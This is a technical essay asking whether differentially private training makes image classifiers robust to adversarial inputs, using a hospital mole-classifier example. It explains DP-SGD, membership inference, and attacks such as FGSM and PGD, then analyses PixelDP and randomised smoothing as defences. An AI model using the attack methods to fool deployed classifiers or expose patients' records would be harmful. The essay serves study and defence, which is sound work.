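# Does training-data privacy make a model robust to adversarial inputs?

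## The two guarantees and the question between them

Differential privacy limits what a trained machine-learning model can reveal about any single record in its training data. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep classifying correctly when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input.

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to sort photographs of moles into benign and malignant, and publishes the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that other clinics can run it. One attacker downloads the weights to find out whether Anna's photograph was in the training data, because its presence would show that she had been a patient. Another attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a malignant mole by amounts too small to see until the network labels it benign. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020)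 names medical imaging and video surveillance as settings where a model has to withstand both kinds of attack. Would training the network so that the first attacker learns almost nothing also make the second attacker's job harder?

### What differential privacy bounds

Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours when they agree on every record but one. Training involves random choices, so a training procedure A can return different weights from the same data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

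Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let S be the event that the published network gives Anna's photograph a malignancy score above 0.99, and suppose S has probability 0.10 when someone else's photograph replaces Anna's in the training set. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so training on Anna's photograph can raise the probability to at most about 0.27 + δ. The inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so the probability cannot fall much below 0.037. An attacker who observes S has only weak evidence about whether Anna's photograph was used in training. The network can still learn that irregular borders are associated with malignancy, since that pattern does not depend on any one patient.

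The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, treats ε ≤ 1 as strong and ε ≤ 10 as a reasonable target for large models. An ε of 10 is a loose limit, because the factor e^ε is then about 22,000 and the inequality alone would let an event of probability 0.10 become certain. For δ, the guide recommends a value well below one divided by the number of records. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being exposed outright, so with 100,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the expected number of exposed patients is one.

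Many papers instead define neighbours as datasets that differ by adding or removing one record. Replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so a replacement guarantee is roughly twice as strong at the same ε. Budgets from papers that use different conventions need to be converted before they can be compared.

The guarantee also holds whatever an attacker later does with the weights. Any prediction or statistic computed from the published network satisfies it with the same ε and δ, provided the computation does not use the training data again. This matters for the hospital, which cannot control the weights once it has released them.

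Two kinds of attack test a model's privacy. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. Model inversion tries to reconstruct recognisable features of a training class from the model, such as the face behind one label of a face recogniser. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) points out that a failed membership attack does not show that a model is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed. Differential privacy is attractive because its bound also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

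### How DP-SGD obtains the guarantee

Ordinary networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm draws a small batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in weight space that most increases the error), and moves the weights a short step the other way. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, adapted this into DP-SGD, which is still the standard private method. One step runs as follows:

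1. Draw a batch by including each training record independently with probability q.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ with respect to the weights θ.
3. Clip the gradient: replace gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖₂ / C). A gradient shorter than the clipping norm C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the batch size.
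5. Subtract η times the result from θ, where η is the learning rate.

The noise has to hide the difference that one record makes to the sum. After clipping, adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so the ratio of change to noise is at most 1/σ or 2/σ, and C does not affect the privacy guarantee. The learning rate does not affect it either, because it is applied after the noise, to a quantity that is already private. An accounting routine therefore computes ε for a chosen δ from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T.

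Abadi and colleagues calculate ε for training with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. Their accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26 under the add-or-remove convention, while the best earlier method gave a looser bound of 9.34. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles ε, to 2.55, which fits the rule of thumb that ε grows with q√T/σ.

The clipping norm C and learning rate η don't enter the privacy budget, but they strongly affect the trained network. In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show one network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, falling from 45% to 31% when C doubles and to 0.1% when C quadruples. When every gradient exceeds the clipping norm, halving C and doubling η leaves the step unchanged, so to a good approximation the product ηC acts as a single step size. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification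 through Scale* (2022) removes this dependence by folding C into the learning rate.

Two networks with identical budgets can thus differ greatly in what they have learned, and a robustness study that reports only ε leaves much of the training recipe unspecified. However, the budget covers only a single training run, so a team that picks C by comparing several runs on the private data loses additional privacy. Bu and colleagues note that most experimental work does not account for this loss.

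### Adversarial examples and how to look for them

For an input x that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is another valid input x′, within a distance r of x, that the model misclassifies. The meaning of r, called the perturbation radius, depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, while the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Images in MNIST, a small benchmark of handwritten digits that many studies of this question use, have 28 × 28 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is therefore a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ₂.

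*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in output. The model's output is the sum of each pixel times its weight. If an attacker moves all n pixels by r, each in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the output, and the total rise is r times n times the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and r = 0.1, the output rises by nearly 8, although each pixel moves by only a tenth of its range.

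This quantity is generally called input sensitivity, or the Lipschitz constant. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the correct class's score exceeds the next highest score by a margin m, and the margin has Lipschitz constant L, then no input change smaller than m/L can alter the prediction. A network can therefore be fragile because its outputs change sharply with the input or because its margins are small, and private training might affect either.

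Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by r in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ loss).

In early FGSM experiments at r = 0.25 in ℓ∞, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. FGSM takes a single step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest harmful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterated version, which takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the input back whenever it is more than r from the original.

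Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. A better attack can only lower this figure, so the measured value may overstate the model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show one way this happens with PGD. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of its loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing one such network's scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

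Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence.

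A certified radius is a proven distance within which no input change can alter the prediction, so it does not depend on attacks. Randomised smoothing, a common way to obtain one, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority answer. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique, whose certificate holds except with a small probability that the user chooses. Robust accuracy under attack is an optimistic estimate of a model's true worst case, while certification gives a pessimistic one.

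### Why a link seems plausible

Differential privacy and adversarial robustness look alike because both limit the effect of a small change. Differential privacy requires training to produce nearly the same distribution over models when one record in the dataset differs. Robustness requires a model to give the same label to two inputs that differ by at most r. This similarity raises the question of whether a procedure that secures one also secures some of the other.

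Tursynbek and colleagues make the intuition more specific. Private training should make each training example stand out less, so it might make the regions of constant prediction around those examples more uniform. They note that this could enlarge the regions or shrink them.

DP-SGD and FGSM use different gradients of the same loss. DP-SGD clips the gradient with respect to the model's weights, while FGSM follows the gradient with respect to the input. In logistic regression, the weight gradient is the prediction error times the input, and the input gradient is the same error times the weights. Clipping the weight gradient therefore doesn't directly limit the input gradient.

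Training with noise does not necessarily make a model robust either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits with random pixel noise, and FGSM still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, about as often as a network trained without noise. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and trains on them, brought the error down to 17.9%. Random noise seldom points in the one direction that does damage, and DP-SGD does not even perturb the inputs, since it adds its noise to the gradients.

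### Three versions of the question

"Does privacy make a model robust?" can be a question about whether the budget (ε, δ) by itself guarantees a limit on input sensitivity, or a minimum robust accuracy at some radius r, for every training procedure that satisfies the inequality. If it did, the hospital could infer a degree of robustness from its privacy certificate. The definition alone provides no such limit, because it compares training sets and never compares two test inputs.

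The question can also be whether networks trained with DP-SGD are usually more or less robust than the same networks trained without it. Experiments and theorems about particular models can address this, and their findings conflict. Cresswell's review concludes that privately trained models tend to be less robust, and *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a similar view from a theorem about small networks. But *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites 2023 work by Zhang and Bu in which differentially private models were also robust.

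A fair comparison must account for ordinary accuracy, which private training usually lowers. Abadi and colleagues reached 98.3% on MNIST without privacy, but 97% at ε = 8 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Because a private network starts with fewer correct answers, its robust accuracy can be lower even if each one is just as hard to overturn. Training for robustness may also change how much a model reveals about its data, as Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) stress in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*.

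The remaining version of the question is whether one model can be both private and robust. This is trivially possible, since a network that answers "benign" to every photograph has ε = 0 and an unlimited certified radius, but such a network is useless. A more useful question is which combinations of ordinary accuracy, privacy budget and robust accuracy at a stated radius a single training run can reach, and how much data and computation they require. Showing that privacy doesn't guarantee robustness, or that privately trained models are less robust on average, doesn't answer this question, because a developer can add a separate robustness method to private training.

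## What the definitions imply, and what they do not

A published classifier's answer depends on its weights θ, which come from the training set, and on the input x. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing the training set while x stays fixed, whereas robustness limits the effect of changing x while θ stays fixed.

*Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018) calls a prediction algorithm private if, at every fixed query point, the distribution of its answer satisfies the privacy inequality as the training set changes. The condition applies separately at x and at a nearby x′, but it does not relate the two answers to each other.

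*A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two definitions are equivalent when "neighbours" can be any two nearby points in a space with a distance. This equivalence is useful to someone who applies differential privacy to a model's inputs. But a hospital that trains with DP-SGD measures distance by the number of training records replaced, so its guarantee covers only those replacements.

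### A private classifier can be fragile

Suppose the hospital ignores its patients' photographs and publishes a rule that labels a mole malignant if sin(1000π·x₁) is positive, where x₁ is the brightness of the first pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule is the same whatever the records contain, so ε = 0 and δ = 0. Moving x₁ by 0.001 in either direction reverses the sign of the sine, so an attacker can flip practically every label with an ℓ∞ change of 0.001. Replacing 1000 with a larger number can make the necessary change arbitrarily small.

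The sine rule is useless for diagnosis, but a useful classifier can also be private and still easy to fool. If the hospital trains an ordinary network on public photographs and never uses its own, the network has ε = 0 with respect to every patient and is as easy to fool as any other ordinary network.

Even if the model must learn from the private records, ε, δ and ordinary accuracy do not guarantee any positive level of robust accuracy. For example, any digit classifier trained with DP-SGD on MNIST, where grey levels run from 0 to 255, can be given an extra rule that adds one to the network's answer whenever an image's grey levels sum to a multiple of 500. This makes correct answers wrong. The rule does not use the training data, so ε and δ stay the same, and ordinary accuracy falls by about one image in 500. But an attacker can reach a multiple of 500 by raising at most 499 of the 784 pixels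 by one grey level each, an ℓ∞ change of about 0.004 when pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1. Robust accuracy at that radius drops to nearly zero.

### A robust classifier can reveal its training data

The opposite failure occurs in a standard type of model, the support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel. Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, write its score as a weighted sum over training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ = ±1:

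f(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²).

Each training input with a non-zero coefficient aᵢ is a support vector. It adds a smooth bump of width h to the score, positive or negative according to its label. The slope of one bump never exceeds 0.61·aᵢ/h, so the score changes slowly with the input when the bumps are wide and the coefficients are small.

Consider a model with one malignant and one benign support vector, 10 units apart in ℓ₂, each with coefficient 1. The score is zero exactly at the points equally distant from both vectors, so no change shorter than 5 units can alter the prediction at the malignant photograph. But a clinic needs both photographs to compute f, so the published file contains them pixel for pixel.

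If one of the released inputs is Anna's photograph, the privacy inequality fails. The probability that the file contains her photograph is 1 when she is in the training set and 0 when someone else replaces her. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no ε can satisfy unless δ = 1. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, call this form of classifier "inherently non-private" for that reason. *DPpack* (2023), which describes a software package for private statistics, points out that releasing the inputs along with the coefficients is nevertheless the usual way to share such a model.

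Rubinstein and colleagues show that the leak comes partly from the file format rather than the function. Their private version replaces the bumps with waves whose frequencies are drawn at random, independently of the data, and then adds noise to the learned coefficients. With high probability, the resulting function is close to the original SVM at every point of a chosen region. Two files can therefore describe nearly the same smooth function even though one exposes patients and the other satisfies the privacy inequality. However, they also prove that no release can be both extremely close to the SVM and extremely private.

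Keeping the training photographs out of the model file is not enough to make a model differentially private. A linear classifier stores only one weight per pixel, but if training is deterministic and replacing one record changes the weights even slightly, the two datasets are certain to produce different weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the probability ratio is then infinite. Such a classifier has no finite ε, but its weights can still be tiny, which makes its output very insensitive to changes in the input.

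### What privacy does bound: the robust generalisation gap

Differential privacy does limit one quantity that involves adversarial examples, which is the gap between a model's average loss under attack on its training records and its average loss under attack on fresh records from the same population. For a model with parameters θ and a labelled record z = (x, y), the loss under attack q(z; θ) is the largest loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, that any input within r of x can cause. In the simplest case, q is 1 if the model mislabels some input within r of x and 0 otherwise.

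1. Fix a record z in the training set D, and let D′ be the same set with an independent fresh record z′ in place of z. For any threshold t, the event q(z; θ) ≥ t depends only on the weights, so its probability under D is at most e^ε times its probability under D′, plus δ.
2. The expected value of q is the integral of these probabilities over t from 0 to 1. Integrating both sides gives E[q(z; A(D))] ≤ e^ε · E[q(z; A(D′))] + δ.
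3. On the left, z is a training record. On the right, the model trained on D′ has never seen z, so z acts as a test record. Averaging over all records and all random training sets gives

expected training loss ≤ e^ε · expected test loss + δ.

Exchanging D and D′ gives the same inequality with "training" and "test" swapped. This version is usually more useful, because models tend to do worse on new records. At ε = 1 and negligible δ, a robust error of 10% on the training set implies an expected robust error of at most 27% on new records.

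The last term assumes a loss between 0 and 1. If the loss can reach B, the term becomes δB, and an unbounded loss such as cross-entropy has no such limit unless δ = 0. The argument holds for any attack. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists the loss on examples generated by PGD among the quantities the argument covers.

The result also has an intuitive explanation. If a model resisted attack on its training records much more often than on other records, an attacker could use that difference for membership inference. The attacker could perturb Anna's photograph and guess that she was in the training set if the model's label did not change. A large robust generalisation gap would make this guess reliable, which differential privacy prevents.

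How tight is the limit? Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe the basic argument as folklore and state the gap as at most e^ε − 1 + δ. At ε = 1 that is already 1.7, which is no restriction on a loss between 0 and 1. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues improve it to

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

and prove that the conversion behind it is the best possible. With δ near zero, the gap is at most 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.91 at ε = 3 and 0.999 at ε = 8. The limit is informative for strong privacy and almost empty at the budgets common in deep learning.

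The limit is even weaker for many published budgets, because they are defined for adding or removing a record, while the argument replaces one. According to *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), a budget of (ε, δ) for adding or removing a record implies (2ε, (e^ε + 1)δ) for replacing one. A reported ε of 1 under the add-or-remove convention therefore becomes 2 for replacement, which limits the gap only to 0.76.

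More data doesn't tighten the limit unless ε also falls. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) stresses that a fixed ε does not by itself imply that the gap vanishes as the training set grows, although it finds stronger guarantees for some algorithms that ignore the order of the records, when the data is discrete. If ε is small enough, a limit on the gap can also hold for nearly every training run, not just on average. One theorem by Dwork and colleagues implies that with about 5,300 records and ε = 0.05, the gap exceeds ten percentage points in at most 5% of runs.

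These formulas use a single pair (ε, δ), while a method such as DP-SGD satisfies a curve of pairs. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses the full curve to show that the expected test loss is at most 1 − f(expected training loss). Here f(a) is a guaranteed minimum for the false-negative rate of any membership test with false-positive rate a. This bound can be considerably stronger than one from a single pair, but it still compares training loss with test loss.

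None of these bounds limits the robust error itself. The sine rule has a robust error of practically 100% on both training and test records, so its gap is zero. A private model's robust error on the training set is a rough guide to its robust error in use, but developers have to reduce that error by some other means. The theorem in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* suggests that private training may even increase it.

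An experiment by Kulynych, Yang and colleagues shows that a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images does not always mean higher robust accuracy on test images. They ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found robust accuracy about 30 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients brought the gap below 10 points at every noise level they tried. A little noise also raised robust accuracy on test images, to about the level achieved by stopping training early, but larger amounts reduced it while the gap stayed small. They left out gradient clipping, so these networks have no formal privacy guarantee. The experiment supports the idea that noise limits overfitting to attacks in networks already being trained to resist them.

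In *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, He, Fu and colleagues (2020) derive a privacy budget and generalisation bounds for adversarial training. Both loosen as the training becomes more robust, although the average-case bound shrinks with the number of records N, in proportion to √(log N)/N.

### A worked example: adding noise to a linear classifier

Logistic regression is simple enough to work out the effect of privacy noise by hand. The classifier gives an input x the score w·x, where w is its weight vector, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. The score's ℓ₂ sensitivity to the input is exactly ‖w‖, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖.

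Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that every input has length at most 1. Training picks the weights w that minimise the average logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖². Their simplest private method, output perturbation, solves this problem exactly and then adds one random vector b to the solution.

The noise must hide the effect of replacing one record. Each of the n records contributes a gradient of length at most 1/n, so replacing one changes the total gradient by at most 2/n. The penalty gives the objective curvature of at least λ in every direction, so the minimiser moves by at most 2/(nλ). The method draws the noise b with a uniformly random direction and a probability density proportional to exp(−nλε‖b‖/2). A shift of 2/(nλ) then changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε, which gives the privacy guarantee with δ = 0.

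In d dimensions, the mean length of b is 2d/(nλε). With n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and d = 100, the mean length is 2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1.

Suppose training without noise gives a weight vector of length 3, and a correctly classified input has a score of 1.5. That input lies 1.5/3 = 0.5 from the boundary. In 100 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so the noise increases the weight vector's length by the Pythagorean theorem but on average does not change the score. At ε = 1 the noise has length 2, so the weight vector's length becomes about √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 and the distance falls to 0.42. At ε = 0.1 the noise has length 20, so the weight vector's length becomes about √(3² + 20²) = 20.2 and the distance falls to 0.07.

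| | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the noise | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Typical length of the published weights | 3 | 3.6 | 20.2 |
| Distance to the boundary if the score stays at 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chance that noise alone flips the prediction | 0 | negligible | 7% to 23% |

The last row accounts for the small part of b that points along x. Its effect on the score has a standard deviation of at most 0.2 at ε = 1, far too little to reverse a score of 1.5. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is between 1 and 2, depending on the length of x, so the noise flips some predictions even without an attack. It also raises some scores, so a few inputs end up 0.1 or 0.2 from the boundary, but an input is extremely unlikely to return to the original distance of 0.5.

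Shrinking the published vector back to length 3 would not help, because the score would shrink in the same proportion. The noise does its damage by changing the direction of the weights. Without noise, the vector points entirely in the useful direction learned in training, but at ε = 0.1 its component in that direction is only about 15% of its length.

The outcome also depends on the number of records and the method, not just the budget. With 100,000 records instead of 10,000, the mean noise length at ε = 0.1 is 2 again, and the distance is back to 0.42. Chaudhuri and colleagues also propose adding the noise to the training objective before minimising it, and find that this generally gives more accurate classifiers at the same ε.

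### Regularisation as a common cause

The penalty strength λ affects both privacy and input sensitivity. A larger λ makes the solution depend less on any one record, since changing one record moves the solution by at most 2/(nλ). It also puts a tighter limit on the length of the weight vector w. At the minimum, λw has the same length as an average of n gradients, each of length at most 1, so ‖w‖ is at most 1/λ before any noise is added. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers this bound from 100 to 10.

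Suppose a researcher trains classifiers with different values of λ and adds noise of the same mean length, 2, to each. At λ = 0.01 the budget is ε = 1, and at λ = 0.1 it is ε = 0.1. The larger penalty lowers ε and also tends to shorten the weights, which reduces input sensitivity. Someone who saw only a plot of sensitivity against ε could wrongly conclude that privacy makes models less sensitive. If the researcher instead fixes λ and lowers ε by adding more noise, sensitivity rises, as in the worked example.

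A stronger penalty can still be a good choice for a private classifier. Suppose that raising λ to 0.1 shortens the noiseless weights from 3 to 1 without changing their direction. The score drops from 1.5 to 0.5, but the distance to the boundary stays at 0.5. At ε = 0.1 the noise has mean length 2 instead of 20, so the distance after noise is about 0.5/√(1² + 2²) = 0.22, three times what it was under the weaker penalty. However, a strong penalty can prevent the classifier from fitting the data well.

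Other settings may cause the same problem in experiments on neural networks. For example, training for fewer steps lowers ε in DP-SGD and may also leave the weights closer to their starting values. A comparison between private and ordinary networks is hard to interpret unless both use the same penalty, number of steps and architecture.

### The premise that would connect them

A robustness guarantee needs a limit on the input sensitivity of every model that training can output, and the privacy definition does not include this assumption. Suppose that, for each such model, the margin by which the correct class wins has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Then a correctly classified input with a margin above Lr keeps its label under every change of size up to r. Robust error at radius r is therefore at most the share of inputs whose margin is Lr or less, counting misclassified inputs as having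 negative margins.

Privacy can now contribute something, because whether a record's margin is Lr or less is a quantity between 0 and 1 to which the earlier argument applies:

expected robust error on test inputs ≤ e^ε · (expected share of training records with margin at most Lr) + δ.

Suppose that L = 3, r = 0.1 in ℓ₂ and ε = 1, and that on average 5% of training records have a margin of 0.3 or less. The expected robust error on new inputs is then at most about 14%. The bound L ensures that perturbations of size r or less cannot change the prediction on records with larger margins, and the privacy budget ε limits how much higher the expected error can be on new inputs than on training records.

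Output perturbation does not satisfy the assumption, because the length of b has no upper limit and the classifier's sensitivity can therefore be arbitrarily large. The hospital could enforce a limit by shrinking any published vector longer than 3 to length 3, without weakening the privacy guarantee. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, this would reduce the typical score from 1.5 to about 0.22. The classifier would then satisfy L = 3 exactly, but the input would still be only 0.07 from the boundary, because the noise has removed most of the margin.

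## Where the privacy inequality does guarantee robustness

The privacy inequality compares the outcomes of a random procedure on two neighbouring databases, which do not have to be training sets. A database can be a single photograph, with each pixel treated as a record. Two slightly different versions of the photograph are then neighbours, and the inequality limits how much a classifier's answer can change between them. When the database is the training set, the inequality gives some robustness to an attacker who tampers with training records, but not to one who alters test images.

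### Noise at prediction time: PixelDP

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presents PixelDP, a defence based on the first of these ideas. Two images are neighbours if they are within the perturbation radius r of each other in a chosen norm. A classifier is (ε, δ)-PixelDP if its scores satisfy the privacy inequality for every such pair. Here ε and δ apply to changes in pixels and are unrelated to the privacy budget of any training run.

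An ordinary network gives the same scores every time it processes an image, so it has no randomness for the inequality to work with. PixelDP adds some with a noise layer:

1. Choose a layer near the input and find Δ, the sensitivity of its output to changes in the image. For noise added directly to the pixels, Δ = 1. For a linear first layer, Δ is a norm of the weight matrix, which training can hold at 1 or below.
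2. Add Gaussian noise to every output of that layer, with standard deviation s = Δ · r · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. This formula requires ε ≤ 1 and sensitivity measured in ℓ₂ at the layer's output.
3. Run the rest of the network as usual. The later layers receive only noisy values, so the final scores satisfy the inequality with the same ε and δ.
4. Repeat with fresh noise many times, average each class's score, and predict the class with the highest average.

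When pixels range from 0 to 1, protecting against an ℓ₂ change of 0.1 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 requires pixel noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the integration step from the argument about the robust generalisation gap works here too. A class's average score at x is at most e^ε times its average score at x′, plus δ. Let p₁ be the top class's average score at x, and p₂ the runner-up's. At any x′ within r, the top class still scores at least (p₁ − δ)/e^ε, and every other class scores at most e^ε · p₂ + δ. The label therefore cannot change if

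p₁ > e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 7.39·p₂ + 0.186. Suppose a digit classifier gives "7" an average score of 0.80 and its nearest rival, "1", a score of 0.05. The threshold is 0.555, so the prediction passes. On any altered image within the radius, "7" keeps a score of at least 0.276 and no other digit exceeds 0.186. If "1" had scored 0.10, the threshold would have been 0.925 and the prediction would have failed, even though there might be no harmful change within the radius.

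A δ of 0.05 would be unacceptable for training records, since in the worst case it exposes one patient in twenty. It is harmless for pixels, because it can shift an average score by at most 0.05 and the condition already allows for that. The certificate can be wrong only if the average over a finite number of noisy runs differs too much from the true average, and more runs make this as unlikely as the user wants.

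To test PixelDP on ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, in front of an existing classifier. With noise set for r = 0.1 in ℓ₂, ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. The system correctly classified 59% of test images and certified those predictions against changes smaller than 0.09. Noise set for r = 1 cut ordinary accuracy to 37.7%. Certifying one prediction typically took 300 noisy runs, which made prediction 42 times slower on CIFAR-10. The defence was much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero, while an adversarially trained network still had 22% accuracy.

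### The same definition in terms of Rényi divergence

The equivalence that Pinot and colleagues prove, mentioned earlier, does not depend on a particular network or type of noise. They measure the difference between two distributions of answers, P and Q, by the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y))^α,

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio P(y)/Q(y), and keeping that below ε is the privacy inequality with δ = 0. Rényi differential privacy instead fixes some α and requires D_α ≤ ε for all neighbours. Pinot and colleagues call a randomised classifier robust if, for almost every natural input x, no x′ within r makes the divergence between the two answer distributions exceed ε. Once "neighbours" means inputs within r, this is the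 same requirement.

This form is convenient for Gaussian noise. If two images are r apart in ℓ₂ and each receives noise of standard deviation s, the divergence between the noisy images is αr²/(2s²). Later layers of the network cannot increase it. With s = 0.25, r = 0.1 and α = 2, the divergence is 0.16.

However, a small divergence does not guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. If a classifier answers "malignant" 51% of the time at x and 49% of the time at x′, the divergence is only 0.0016 at α = 2, but the majority answer changes. Certifying the label also requires a margin, which PixelDP's condition on p₁ and p₂ provides.

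Pinot and colleagues suggest that an application needing both privacy and robustness could address them together with the same tools. The same mathematics applies to both, but noise calibrated to hide a change in pixels does not hide a change in the training set, so each guarantee needs separate noise, added in a different place.

### A tighter radius from randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that anyone can certify from Gaussian noise and the class probabilities alone. Suppose the underlying network assigns the top class to a share p₁ of the noisy copies of x, and the runner-up to a share p₂. The majority answer then stays the same for every change shorter, in ℓ₂, than

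R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The proof is easy to picture with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud, and the network labels a share p₁ of it malignant. An attacker who alters x moves the whole cloud. For any direction of movement, the worst possible network has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to that direction and labels everything beyond it benign. For a share p₁ of the cloud to be labelled malignant, the boundary must lie s·Φ⁻¹(p₁) from x, so the cloud's centre must move that far before half the copies are labelled benign. No larger radius can be guaranteed, because the actual network might be this worst one.

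In the earlier worked example, the linear classifier's input lay 0.5 from the boundary. With s = 0.25, about 97.7% of noisy copies fall on the correct side. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, exactly the true distance.

The smoothing formula certifies a much larger radius than PixelDP does. For example, if s = 0.25 and "7" wins 80% of the noisy copies while "1" wins 5%, it certifies a radius of 0.31, whereas PixelDP's condition, with the Gaussian formula above and the best choice of ε and δ, certifies about 0.11. The privacy inequality gives a smaller radius because it allows the same factor e^ε for every event, whatever the shape of the Gaussian. Cohen and colleagues gave the method a new name because their proof does not use differential privacy.

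On ImageNet, their classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, with 44% ordinary accuracy. For scale, an attacker limited to a radius of 1 can change a thousand pixels by 8 grey levels out of 255.

### Input noise protects no training record

If the hospital applied smoothing to the support vector machine described earlier, it could certify a large radius around each input, but the published file would still contain Anna's photograph.

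The same holds for a model that does not store photographs outright. The noise in PixelDP or smoothing hides small differences between two queries, and its size depends on r, not on the effect of replacing Anna's record. That replacement may change the weights, and the smoothed answers too, by any amount. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that private training does not necessarily produce a PixelDP model, and that their own training method does not make the training data private.

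### Hiding the query instead

Jin and colleagues use certified robustness to protect the details of the input someone submits, rather than the training data. Suppose a patient sends her health record to an online service, and an onlooker sees only the answer "high risk". If every record within a radius R of hers would have received the same answer, the onlooker cannot tell from it which of those records she sent. They call this Robust Privacy. An onlooker who has to guess between her record and one other inside the radius is right with probability at most 1/2 + α/2, where α now stands for the chance that the certificate is wrong. At α = 0.01, this bound is 50.5%.

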